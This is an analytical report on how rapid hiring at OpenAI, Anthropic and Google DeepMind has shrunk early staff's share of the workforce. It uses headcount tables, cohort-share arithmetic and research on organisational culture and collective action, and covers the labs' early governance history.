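# Headcount growth and the influence of early employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

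## Three laboratories, their headcounts and the shrinking share of early staff

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable artificial intelligence systems in the world. Each began as a small research team and attracted early members who worried that advanced AI could cause serious harm. By 2026 they employed thousands of people, many of them in product, sales, policy and operations. Newcomers outnumber the early staff by a margin that is easy to calculate. It is harder to tell whether the early staff have lost influence, because that depends on who got their way in particular decisions.

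Google DeepMind is the oldest of the three. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own research group in California, and named the combined unit Google DeepMind. It is a division of Google and has no shareholders of its own. Its main product is the Gemini family of models.

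Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in San Francisco in December 2015. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. OpenAI's best-known product is the chatbot ChatGPT.

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026,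 in the largest public offering on record, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

### Headcounts since 2023

Headcount is the number of people a company employs on a given date, excluding contractors. The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* provides the most useful figures for the year after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 that November, and Anthropic from 85 at the start of the year to 300 near the end. Other young AI companies grew at a similar rate. The model developer Cohere went from 150 to 275 employees, and the video company Synthesia from 139 to 300.

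The best later figure for Anthropic comes from its own registration filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that the filing lists roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. OpenAI has made no comparable filing. Its figure for March 2026 comes from the *Financial Times*, which cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge. Tetley's *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (2026) relays the newspaper's report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year.

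The table also carries estimates from Revelio Labs (2026), a firm that sells workforce data. They disagree badly with the other OpenAI figures.

| Date | OpenAI, press figures | OpenAI, Revelio estimate | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | | 7 (the co-founders) | The Information |
| Start of 2023 | | | 85 | The Information |
| February 2023 | 375 | | | The Information |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 3,124 | 300 | The Information; Revelio Labs |
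| End of 2024 | | 4,725 | about 940 | Revelio Labs; EconoTimes |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | 8,532 | | Tetley; Revelio Labs |
| May 2026 | | | around 3,000 | The Information |
| June 2026 | | 10,021 | | Revelio Labs |
| 30 September 2026 | | | about 5,300 | EconoTimes |
| End of 2026 | 8,000 (reported plan) | | | Tetley |

According to press figures, OpenAI's headcount grew almost sixfold in the 28 months to March 2026. Anthropic's grew by nearly the same factor in 21 months, and in September 2026 it was about 62 times what it had been at the start of 2023.

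OpenAI's figure of 8,000 is a target, not an actual headcount. To reach it, the company would have had to add close to 400 people a month, net of departures, from April to December. Revelio's estimate of OpenAI's headcount rose by 17% in the second quarter of 2026. If the real headcount had grown at that pace for three quarters, it would have ended the year near 7,300, so the target was ambitious but not absurd.

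Google DeepMind has no column because Alphabet, Google's parent, reports one headcount for the whole group. British law requires DeepMind's UK company to report its average number of staff in its annual accounts, but that figure excludes colleagues on Google's American payroll. DeepMind also merged in 2023 with Google Brain, which had existed since 2011, so part of that year's jump in staff came from people who had worked on similar problems at Google for a decade and only changed departments. Anyone measuring Google DeepMind's early staff must first decide whether to count them.

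### Why published counts disagree

Revelio's headcount for OpenAI was four times the press figure in late 2023 and a little under twice that figure's counterpart in early 2026. Because the ratio changed, no fixed correction can convert one series into the other.

Part of the explanation is that firms such as Revelio build their estimates largely from online professional profiles, where people can list any employer they like. A contractor, an intern from two summers ago or someone who builds software on OpenAI's models can all list OpenAI. Payroll records avoid this problem, but outsiders seldom see them.

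Some details suggest that Revelio's estimate doesn't closely match OpenAI's actual workforce. Revelio lists the staff under the nonprofit, OpenAI Foundation, which it classes as a financial services company. It classes 31% of them as engineers and slightly more than a third each as sales and marketing staff and as finance and operations staff. It has no separate category for researchers and may count them as engineers. It also counts 427 people in South Asia with a median salary of $13,000 and 102 in sub-Saharan Africa with a median of $21,000. Pay at that level looks more like contract work than direct employment at OpenAI, though this is a guess. But these two regions total only 529 people, far too few to explain a gap of about 4,000. Revelio's count for North America alone, 7,457 in June 2026, is well above the press figure for worldwide staff three months earlier.

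The choice of legal entity is another source of error in headcounts. OpenAI consists of a foundation and a business, and it has also been buying companies. Tetley lists Astral, Promptfoo, Neptune and Software Applications among its recent deals. A count may or may not include the staff of a newly acquired firm, depending on whether the deal has closed and whose payroll they are on.

Anthropic's figures conflict too, probably because one from May 2026 was already out of date at the time. The Information's organisation chart, last updated on 18 May 2026, put the company at around 3,000. To reach 5,300 by the end of September, Anthropic would have had to add more than 500 people a month over the summer, against an average of about 210 a month since the end of 2024. Personnel expenses also make such fast hiring unlikely. EconoTimes gives a total of $3.152 billion for the first half of 2026, or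 about $525 million a month. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports a third-quarter total that works out at about $570 million a month. A rise of 8% would be surprisingly small if the workforce had just grown by three quarters. This comparison is not conclusive, because stock awards make up much of the expense and can bunch in one period.

### The share of early staff, worked through

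An early cohort is everyone a lab employed on a chosen early date, such as OpenAI's 770 employees in November 2023. Its cohort share is the fraction of today's headcount that belongs to that cohort. This share depends on attrition, the fraction of staff who leave each year, voluntarily or not, and on the growth of the company's headcount.

Suppose the cohort starts with N₀ people and loses a fraction *a* of its remaining members every year. After one year N₀(1 − *a*) of them are left, after two years N₀(1 − *a*)², and after *t* years N₀(1 − *a*)^*t*. If the company by then employs N*t* people in total, then

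cohort share = N₀(1 − *a*)^*t* / N*t*

Assuming no attrition gives the cohort's maximum possible share of headcount. For OpenAI in March 2026, that maximum is 770 / 4,500, or 17%.

At a more realistic attrition rate of 15% a year, about 527 of the 770 would remain after the 2.33 years from November 2023 to March 2026 (0.85^2.33 ≈ 0.68). They would make up just under 12% of the 4,500 employees. If OpenAI reached 8,000 employees at the end of 2026, about 465 would remain, or 6%.

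The 15% is an assumption chosen for illustration, and somebody else could reasonably pick another number. How much depends on it?

| Early cohort | Measured against | No attrition | 5% a year | 15% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 770 in November 2023 | 4,500 in March 2026 | 17% | 15% | 12% | 7% |
| OpenAI, 770 in November 2023 | 8,000 at end of 2026 (plan) | 10% | 8% | 6% | 3% |
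| Anthropic, 300 in December 2023 | 5,300 in September 2026 | 6% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Anthropic, 940 at end of 2024 | 5,300 in September 2026 | 18% | 16% | 13% | 10% |

Dilution through hiring caused much more of the fall in early employees' share of staff at both companies than departures did. At OpenAI, hiring alone would have cut the 2023 staff's share from 100% to 17%, and attrition of 15% a year takes off about another five points. If the company had stayed at 770 employees and replaced each leaver, the same attrition rate would have left it with 68% of its 2023 staff in March 2026.

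As the last row of the table shows, at least 82% of the people who worked at Anthropic in September 2026 had joined after the end of 2024.

The choice of headcount series changes the result more than the choice of attrition rate. Revelio's estimates for OpenAI give a ceiling of 37% (3,124 / 8,532), while press figures for the same period give 17%. Dividing the well-known press figure of 770 by Revelio's 8,532 gives 9%, but that result is meaningless because the two numbers count different sets of people.

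The formula has weaknesses besides its inputs. It needs the early cohort's attrition rate, and a company-wide rate may be a poor substitute because it mostly describes newcomers when most employees have arrived within two years. Departures are also uneven over time. Stock that vests over several years gives employees a reason to stay until a vesting date, and a dispute over strategy can lead a whole team to leave within a month. Revelio sells an attrition rate for OpenAI alongside its headcounts, but a rate calculated from the same profiles would have the same flaws.

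Anthropic's listing may soon change the pattern there. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Early employees, whose shares have had the longest to rise in value, can now sell some of them, and some may decide that they no longer need the job. Others may stay because they have so much left to sell. The shares have traded for only two weeks, which is too short a time to tell which effect is stronger.

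### What gives an employee weight besides numbers

In a petition or ballot, where each person counts once, a cohort's share of staff comes close to measuring its influence. In November 2023, 386 people made a majority of OpenAI's staff, and all of them were by definition in that year's cohort. In March 2026 a majority took 2,251 people. Even if all 527 members of the 2023 cohort assumed to remain had agreed, they would have needed more than 1,700 later arrivals to join them.

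Early staff can keep their influence as their share of the headcount shrinks, because most decisions at a company are not made by vote. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders were at the opening bell on its first day on the stock exchange, and the caption to a Scripps News photograph lists their current posts as chief executive, president, chief compute officer, chief science officer, chief architect, head of public benefit and interpretability research lead. They still run the company and much of its research, although their share of the headcount has fallen since 2021 to 0.13%, or seven people out of 5,300.

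At OpenAI, an early member gained authority during the company's fastest growth. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays reporting by The Verge that Brockman, a co-founder and the company's president, had taken over more and more of its daily operations as other executives left during 2026. Altman remained chief executive. Brockman's rank rose because of departures, whereas in the formula above departures only make an early cohort smaller.

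Founders are unusual among early employees, though, so it would be a mistake to generalise from them. A safety researcher who joined OpenAI in 2019 as its eightieth employee does not have a founder's claim to a post. The Information's chart names 64 people with power at Anthropic, including outside directors and the members of an oversight body. That number is equal to about 1% of the September headcount. An early employee who is not among the 64 may have dropped in rank in practice, without any change of title, because new layers of management were added above them.

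Under the terms in Anthropic's filing, the financially disinterested trustees of an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Hiring does not change that percentage. Ordinary shares also carry votes, but even a large early holding cannot outvote the founders on these matters. Employees other than the founders get Class E stock, which votes only on certain limited matters and carries no right to profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, employees have a formal role in overruling it, but only alongside the founders, and the filing's summary of the Class E stock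 does not distinguish between someone hired in 2021 and someone hired last month.

Employees with scarce skills have another kind of bargaining power, since their employer loses something when they leave. Pay figures suggest how much. Kabir calculates that the average Anthropic employee cost the company $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, and mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. According to Yang Liang (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, stock compensation made up $1.1 billion of Anthropic's $1.7 billion staff bill for that quarter. Yang also quotes the company's view, from the filing, that density of talent matters more than quantity. A firm that believes this will listen to a researcher it cannot replace. But Anthropic's staff costs fell from more than twice its revenue in 2023 to only 15% of it in the first nine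 months of 2026, so the company can now afford to outbid rivals for a successor. Employees with scarce skills also need not have joined early, as the researcher Meta recruited shows.

The same is true of access to the people in charge. An early employee may be able to message a founder directly, while a later one has to go through three managers. But newcomers can also gain that access, and they can keep it after giving up their post. Long Yue, in *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*, summarises *Financial Times* reporting from August 2026 in which an insider described OpenAI's executives as competing for Altman's attention. Fidji Simo, who had been widely seen as Altman's second-in-command, had by then become a part-time adviser. Two people said that Simo still talked with staff almost every day, and one thought Simo was still in control behind the scenes. OpenAI said Simo was carrying out an adviser's normal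 duties. The accounts are anonymous and come from a company going through roughly its fifth reorganisation of the year, but they suggest that job titles at OpenAI were an unreliable guide to whom Altman listened to.

In principle, a shrinking group of early employees could preserve its standards by writing the interview questions and having the last word on candidates. Rapid growth makes this hard to sustain. Anthropic's workforce grew by at least 4,360 people in 21 months from a base of 940, adding more than four new colleagues for every person there at the start. Interviewers also had to assess replacements for those who left and the many more candidates they turned down. Well before the end of that period, most of the people available to conduct interviews had joined after 2024. Early staff could keep control only by reserving final approval for a few of their number, and it is unclear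 how many candidates those few could seriously examine at 200 hires a month.

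## What research predicts about culture and joint action as a firm grows

The cohort share calculated above measures only headcount, not whether newcomers adopt the early staff's norms or whether the two groups would ever act together against management. Social scientists were studying both questions long before the AI labs existed. Their evidence comes mostly from simulations, small firms and paid games, so applying it to a company of 5,000 requires some care.

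### What hiring does to a norm by itself

Take a firm of 100 people and score each person's commitment to a norm, such as reporting a safety problem even if that delays a launch, from 0 to 1. The average is 0.9. Over a year the firm loses 10 people at random and hires 110, so it ends with 200. The recruits average 0.5. The firm's new average is

(90 × 0.9 + 110 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.68

The average has dropped by almost a quarter, although nobody has changed their mind. If the firm keeps doubling on the same terms, the average falls to 0.58, then to 0.54, and approaches the recruits' 0.5. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any of the labs.

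The result depends far more on whom the firm hires than on who leaves. If recruits are at 0.8, the average after one year is about 0.85. If they are at 0.5, the average is 0.70 when the ten leavers were lukewarm (0.5 each) and just under 0.68 when they were fully committed (1.0 each).

Simple mixing leaves out anything that happens to people after they join. Most accounts of company culture are about exactly that.

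### Harrison and Carroll's simulation

In *Keeping the Faith*, a 1991 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, the organisational researchers J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll used a computer model that repeatedly simulates hiring, socialisation and departures. Each simulated employee has a score between 0 and 1 for how well they fit the culture management wants.

1. The firm hires enough people to fill vacancies and to grow. Applicants' scores vary, and a more selective firm takes on people with higher ones.
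2. Everybody's score shifts. Managers pull it towards their ideal, and colleagues pull it towards the average of the people already there. New employees are the easiest to move.
3. Some people leave. Anyone may go, but those who fit badly are more likely to.

After many rounds the researchers look at the average score and at how widely scores vary.

The simulated cultures tended to settle at a stable level even as people joined and left. Unlike in simple mixing, fast growth and high turnover didn't necessarily ruin them. A growing firm has many new employees, and socialisation changes new employees most. Turnover can even strengthen a culture, because average commitment rises when the people who leave are less committed than their replacements.

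A cruder calculation gives an idea of how much socialisation can do. It uses the firm from the illustration and assumes that everyone closes half of their remaining distance to 0.9 each year. The firm doubles each year for three years, then stops growing but still replaces the 10% who leave.

| End of year | Headcount | Average, mixing only | Average, with socialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
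| 1 | 200 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 800 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 4 (no growth) | 800 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 5 (no growth) | 800 | 0.53 | 0.84 |

With socialisation, the firm could keep doubling indefinitely and its average would stay near 0.76. When growth stops, the average regains most of what it lost. By the end of year 5, fewer than one employee in ten was there at the start, so a norm can outlast nearly all the people who brought it. But it is generous to assume that socialisation halves the distance every year, and this requires someone to have the time to do it.

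It also matters who socialises staff. When colleagues pull one another towards the current average, they become more alike but don't bring that average back up. Only socialisation by managers, better hiring or the departure of poor fits can do that. *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (Harrison and Carroll, 2021; first published in 2006) extends the model to mergers, top management teams and terrorist organisations, among other subjects. LaPlante (2006), in an article on the merger work for Stanford's business school, reports that selective hiring, socialisation by managers and the departure of people who felt out of place had the strongest effects. That list doesn't include pressure from peers, which was also part of the model. In the same article, Carroll cautioned that the advice to let misfits go rested on a theoretical model with specific assumptions.

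In the merger simulations, growth of the merged firm did slow the blending of the two workforces' cultures, while shrinking sped it up. This is relevant to the merger that created Google DeepMind.

Results also depend on who influences whom. In *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, Carroll and Harrison built a model in which every member influences every other and the weight of each tie changes with how alike the two people are. When influence followed entry cohorts, higher turnover strengthened the network and made the culture more stable, the opposite of what a simple dilution account would predict.

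The researchers chose the model's rules, so its results are not evidence that real firms behave this way. One of those rules is that the score measures fit with what management wants. If executives who used to want caution start to want faster releases, hiring, training and promotion will spread the new ideal as efficiently as they spread the old one. The early staff will then be the ones who fit badly and, in the model, leave.

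### The Stanford study of young technology firms

Researchers at the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies observed something close to this in young Silicon Valley technology firms, which they followed through the 1990s. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) describes how founders' ideas about employment shaped the first 100 firms studied, all in their first decade. The sample later grew to 173.

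Interviewers asked each founder what model of organisation they had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive what model they had in mind now. The researchers sorted the answers by what was meant to keep people at the firm, how it chose them and how it was meant to control their work. There are 36 possible combinations, but most of the firms fell in or near five of them. The table uses the definitions of these five models in *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) and shows the share of founders who held each model or a near variant.

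| Model | What keeps people | Basis for hiring | Control of work | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Peers and culture | 34% |
| Commitment | Belonging ("love") | Fit with the group | Peers and culture | 13% |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 11% |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct oversight | 7% |
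| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 6% |
| No coherent model | | | | 30% |

The star model is based on academic science, and 42% of the medical technology and research firms started with it, compared with under 2% of the other firms. An AI lab that recruits brilliant researchers and leaves them alone is close to this model. A lab that screens applicants for belief in its mission also has some features of the commitment model.

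*Labor Pains* tests whether changing the model causes employees to leave. Of the 173 firms, 101 supplied usable turnover figures, covering 327 firm-years between 1991 and 1995. The paper measures change by counting the dimensions, from zero to three, on which the chief executive's model differed from the founder's. The firms lost an average of 13% of their staff a year, close to the 15% assumed for the labs above.

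Turnover rose with each dimension that changed. In the simplest regression, predicted turnover was about 7% a year for a firm that kept its founding model and about 21% for one that had changed all three dimensions. The article puts the difference at 3.92 points, which is too low. The regression predicts the square root of turnover, and the 3.92 comes from squaring the coefficient without first adding the constant. The association held after controls for size, age, industry, venture funding and a change of chief executive were added. Rapid growth raised turnover in some versions of the analysis but not in others.

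Baron and colleagues calculate that a firm that loses 13% of a cohort each year keeps 43% of it after six years, while a firm that loses 26% a year keeps 16%.

The firms did not report departures by length of service, so Baron and colleagues inferred who had left from the mix of staff who remained. For each dimension that had changed, the share of employees with six months' service or less was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share with five years or more was about 4.6 points lower. These differences held after they controlled for recent turnover, so higher overall turnover alone does not explain them. The most likely explanation is that long-serving employees left, but Baron and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and warn against drawing strong inferences from it.

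Some changes seemed to hurt more than others. Firms that dropped the commitment or star model for an incoherent one had significantly higher turnover than firms that kept either model, while moving from engineering to bureaucracy did less harm than other routes into bureaucracy. However, only five firms made the first of these moves, and only one went from star to bureaucracy. No firm in the sample went from commitment to bureaucracy, which may be the most relevant path for a mission-driven lab that grows into a large corporation.

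Turnover was also higher after a new chief executive took over, but that effect faded once the researchers controlled for changes in the employment model. Changing the model may have driven out more people when the first chief executive was still in charge, although the statistical support is weak. Baron and colleagues suggest that such a leader reminds employees daily of how far the firm has strayed from its original deal. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) examined whether firms survived, went public and gained in value. They argue that, by these measures too, changing the employment model destabilised a young firm more than replacing its founder with an outsider. According to Stanford GSB (2007), a new leader alone did not significantly raise the failure rate.

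Among the firms the project studied, turnover was lower the longer a firm had been public, perhaps because options were approaching their vesting dates. But founders told the interviewers that going public could reduce motivation. One founder, at a biotechnology instruments company, had worried about what would happen once staff were free to sell their shares.

These results have three limitations. The researchers did not know when each firm had changed its model, so in some cases high turnover may have come first and prompted the change. They think this unlikely, partly because interviewees often described culture change as divisive and never described it as a response to turnover. Founders were also recalling their original ideas years later. Finally, the firms were small. The median firm had about 40 employees at the start of a year, and the largest had about 1,700, a size OpenAI and Anthropic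 passed some time ago.

### How large a committed minority has to be

Early staff who stay may still want to defend or revive a norm. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (*Science*, 2018), Damon Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Andrea Baronchelli tested how many determined people it takes to change a convention.

The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software randomly paired people within a group and showed each pair a photograph of a face, and each person typed a name for it. They earned a little money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Nobody could see the whole group, but after enough rounds everyone in it was using the same name.

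The researchers then sent in confederates who always used the same alternative name, whatever their partners did. This committed minority ranged from roughly 15% to 35% of the group. Most of the ordinary participants switched to the new name when the minority made up about a quarter of the group or more, while the old name survived in groups with smaller minorities. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference.

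The 25% threshold may not apply to a company. It matched the researchers' mathematical prediction for groups of this kind, but the same mathematics gives other thresholds when people remember more of their past encounters. A 2011 simulation by Jierui Xie and colleagues, with different rules, put the tipping point near 10%. Participants in the experiment also had no reason to prefer one name to another, whereas the choice between shipping a model and testing it for another month affects bonuses, careers and possibly other people's safety. The experiment had no managers, and its confederates never tired and had no jobs to lose.

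The existence of a threshold should carry over to firms. A determined minority may achieve almost nothing until it reaches a certain size, but slightly above that size it can change the whole group. This can work against early staff as easily as for them. In a firm that doubles in a year and loses 10% of its staff, newcomers make up 55% of the workforce after twelve months. If half of them bring the same firmly held habit from a previous employer, that group exceeds a quarter of the workforce while the original staff still make up 45%.

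The relevant group is also the people an employee works with. In a company of 4,500, 300 committed safety staff would be under 7% of the workforce, but if they all worked in a research division of 1,000, they would be 30% of that division. Hiring 2,000 salespeople would lower their share of the company without changing their share of the division. The hiring would still matter if decisions about releases moved from the division to a product committee.

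### Why large staffs seldom act together

People who share a norm may still not make a joint demand. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He studied goods that everybody in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to obtain them, such as a wage rise for a whole factory. Each member bears the full burden of their own effort but gets only a share of the benefit. In a large group, one person's effort hardly changes the outcome, so it is rational to leave the work to others. If everyone reasons this way, nobody acts, even when all of them would gain.

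In symbols, a person who cares only about the outcome joins if

Δ*p* × *b* > *c*

where Δ*p* is how much their joining raises the chance of success, *b* is what success is worth to them and *c* is what joining costs. Say that one more signature in a team of ten raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, and that in a company of 4,500 it raises it by 0.01. For the same personal cost, the employee of the large company must value success 500 times as much. (These are again invented numbers.)

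Olson described several ways groups can still act together. In a small group, one member may care enough about the goal to take on the whole burden alone. A large group can offer rewards that only participants get, or punish people who don't take part; unions have historically done both. Friends can apply similar pressure informally, since hardly anyone wants to be the only person on their team who didn't sign a joint letter.

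In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argued that Olson's claim that larger groups are less able to act together holds only for some goods. A published safety policy is no harder to win for 5,000 employees than for 50, and one employee's benefit doesn't reduce another's. A larger staff is also more likely to include the handful of people with enough interest, money and time to win the policy for everyone. By this argument, the number of committed people matters more for such goods than their share of the staff, and growth alone doesn't make joint action less likely.

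People who joined a lab to prevent a disaster may not make Olson's calculation. Some will sign because they think it is right, even if they expect to lose. Colleagues who came for the salary have less reason to sign, so the make-up of new hires matters in his theory, as it did in the mixing example.

### Thresholds and cascades

Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes people who watch one another before acting, whereas Olson's employees decide alone. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. This threshold may reflect fear, conviction or a wish not to look foolish.

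His best-known example has 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. The next has a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting.

Suppose the person with threshold 1 instead needs two others to riot before joining. The first person breaks a window, but nobody now has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.50 and 49.51, but an observer would describe the first as a violent mob and the second as peaceful citizens with one troublemaker.

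Granovetter found the same jump with smoother distributions. If 100 people's thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, only a few people act when the spread is narrow. Once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number who end up joining jumps from about 6 to nearly 100. Turnout is therefore a poor guide to opinion, because a petition with 20 names may come from a staff that was one signature away from everyone signing.

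Hiring can break a chain of this kind even if no early employee changes. Suppose the thresholds are percentages of the staff, from 0% to 99%, and the company adds 100 newcomers who will act only if half the company already has. The person with a threshold of 0% still goes first, but one person in 200 is only 0.5% and the next colleague needs 1%, so the cascade stops. If employees respond to the number of people acting instead of the percentage, the original 100 all join, and the newcomers follow because half the company has then acted. Nobody knows which way employees count, and in a company of thousands many probably look only at their own team.

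The letter that OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023 may well have spread as a cascade, since it gathered names within days and employees could see the total rising.

### Letters, resignation threats and strikes

Signing a letter takes a minute and doesn't reduce the signer's pay. The main risk is retaliation, which becomes less likely as more people sign, because a company can sideline five employees far more easily than five hundred. Organisers can reduce the risk further by keeping names secret until they have enough of them. Late signers risk almost nothing, so letters can spread quickly, but for the same reason a signature is weak evidence of resolve.

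Strikers lose wages from the first day and must keep deciding whether to stay out. Each person who returns to work makes it harder for the rest to continue, so participation can fall in a cascade as well as grow in one. American law forbids employers to dismiss ordinary employees for a lawful strike over pay or conditions, but lets them hire permanent replacements. Supervisors have no such protection, and it is less clear that the law covers a protest about which models a company releases or who buys them. Employees with unvested stock risk losing that as well as their salary.

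Employees who threaten to resign give up no more than they would by signing a letter, but if they have to carry out the threat, they lose at least as much as they would in a strike. A rival's promise to hire everyone who leaves removes much of that loss. Management has to guess how many would really go, and if it gives in early, nobody learns the actual number.

### Predictions for the three labs

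The models disagree in places, but they lead to expectations that the labs' history could contradict.

1. A norm should weaken fastest while a lab is hiring fastest and regain some strength when hiring slows. If it goes on weakening after that, hiring is probably not the cause, and a change in what management wants becomes the better explanation.
2. Long-serving staff should leave in clusters after a lab changes the basis on which they joined, for example when it moves from open-ended research to product deadlines. Growth alone should produce fewer such clusters. Of two labs that grow equally fast, the one that keeps its founding model should hold on to more of its early cohort.
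3. Keeping the founder in charge should not prevent those departures if the founder is the person changing the model.
4. Safety norms should last longest in teams that choose their own recruits and where committed people remain a sizeable minority, even as those people become a tiny part of the company.
5. Most joint action should come from single teams or from a few dozen people who care a great deal. Workforce-wide action should need a stake that nearly everybody shares, such as their job or the value of their stock, together with a low price for joining. Frequent costly action by whole workforces over safety policy would count heavily against Olson.
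6. Participation should be erratic. Similar grievances should sometimes draw a handful of people and sometimes almost everyone, depending on who signs first and whether others can see it. If turnout instead falls steadily as headcount rises, simple dilution explains it better than thresholds do.
7. Letters should greatly outnumber strikes, and threats to resign should be most credible when another employer has already offered jobs.

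## 2010–2020: small research teams at DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind and OpenAI did most of their product and sales hiring in 2021 or later. If safety-minded employees lost arguments before then, it cannot have been because of an influx of new staff. The period shows how much influence early staff had before that hiring.

### What DeepMind's founders asked of Google

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating DeepMind's sale, and Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014. In 2019, Hodson revealed in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. Under the agreement, a panel called the Ethics Board would control any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks.

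One anonymous source told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most valuable technology. Another said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it.

The founders also obtained a limit on military use. Turner, a former research scientist at the lab, writes in the 2026 essay *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis has said the sale agreement ruled out using DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". The *New York Times* article *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* (2018) describes the ban as covering military and surveillance work. Intelligence and surveillance overlap but are not the same, so the ban's exact scope is uncertain.

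Ordinary researchers seem to have had no direct part in setting these terms. Senior barristers drafted the review agreement, and the DeepMind people on the board were the company's founders. But the researchers' readiness to leave gave bargaining power, mostly to Hassabis. Hodson found that many felt closer to Hassabis and the lab's mission than to Google. Google preferred to keep them through DeepMind rather than lose them to Facebook or Apple.

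Researchers at DeepMind had limited control over their own work. Some complained to Hodson about the layers of internal approval they needed before submitting a paper to a journal or conference. In November 2018 Google took over DeepMind's health division, which made an app to warn hospital doctors when patients were deteriorating. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. The takeover angered employees in the division, and people close to the team expected more of them to leave after it was complete.

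In December 2017, Mike Bracken quit the outside panel that reviewed the health work over concerns that it was window-dressing, according to several people familiar with the matter. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that it was more radical than Bracken had expected, because its members could speak publicly about what they saw.

### The bid for independence, which failed in 2021

DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more independence from Google. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (May 2021) summarizes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the talks. One proposal was to give DeepMind a nonprofit's legal structure, on the grounds that no single company should control AI as powerful as the founders hoped to build. Google replied that this made no sense given how much it had invested. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 alone.

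According to Fudzilla (2021), Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the talks were over. A board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. Suleyman, who had moved from DeepMind to Google, sat on the board, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join. The lab therefore had some say in the reviews but was well short of a majority. Publicly, DeepMind said it still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

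Hiring explains little of this defeat. Hassabis and Legg still ran the lab, and staff rarely left. Hodson counted three AI engineers and a prominent security engineer who left in the early months of 2019. Google owned all the shares, and the founders had little leverage except the threat to leave. Leaving was expensive for them because Alphabet had reportedly delayed by two years the date on which they could leave with their full payment from the sale.

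Turner quotes Hassabis as later explaining that he first wanted "trustless" safety guarantees, which would hold whatever Google's executives wanted, but then decided to build trust and have a seat at the table instead. Under that arrangement, a researcher's influence depends on one person.

### OpenAI's early openness and its Charter

Fear of Google was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI. In emails from 2015, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman suggested to Musk that someone other than Google should build advanced AI first. He wanted to start with seven to ten people and to make safety "a first-class requirement". Under his plan, a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would get "startup-like compensation".

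In another email, which OpenAI published during its legal fight with Musk, Altman proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule, so a researcher who objected to a release could then have cited their own contract.

When OpenAI launched that December, it encouraged its researchers to publish their papers and code and promised to share any patents, which appealed to many academics. About three weeks later, in January 2016, Sutskever wrote to the other founders that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, in part because it helped recruitment, but that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. While the whole staff could still fit in one room, OpenAI's leaders were already planning to drop a norm that some recruits had joined for.

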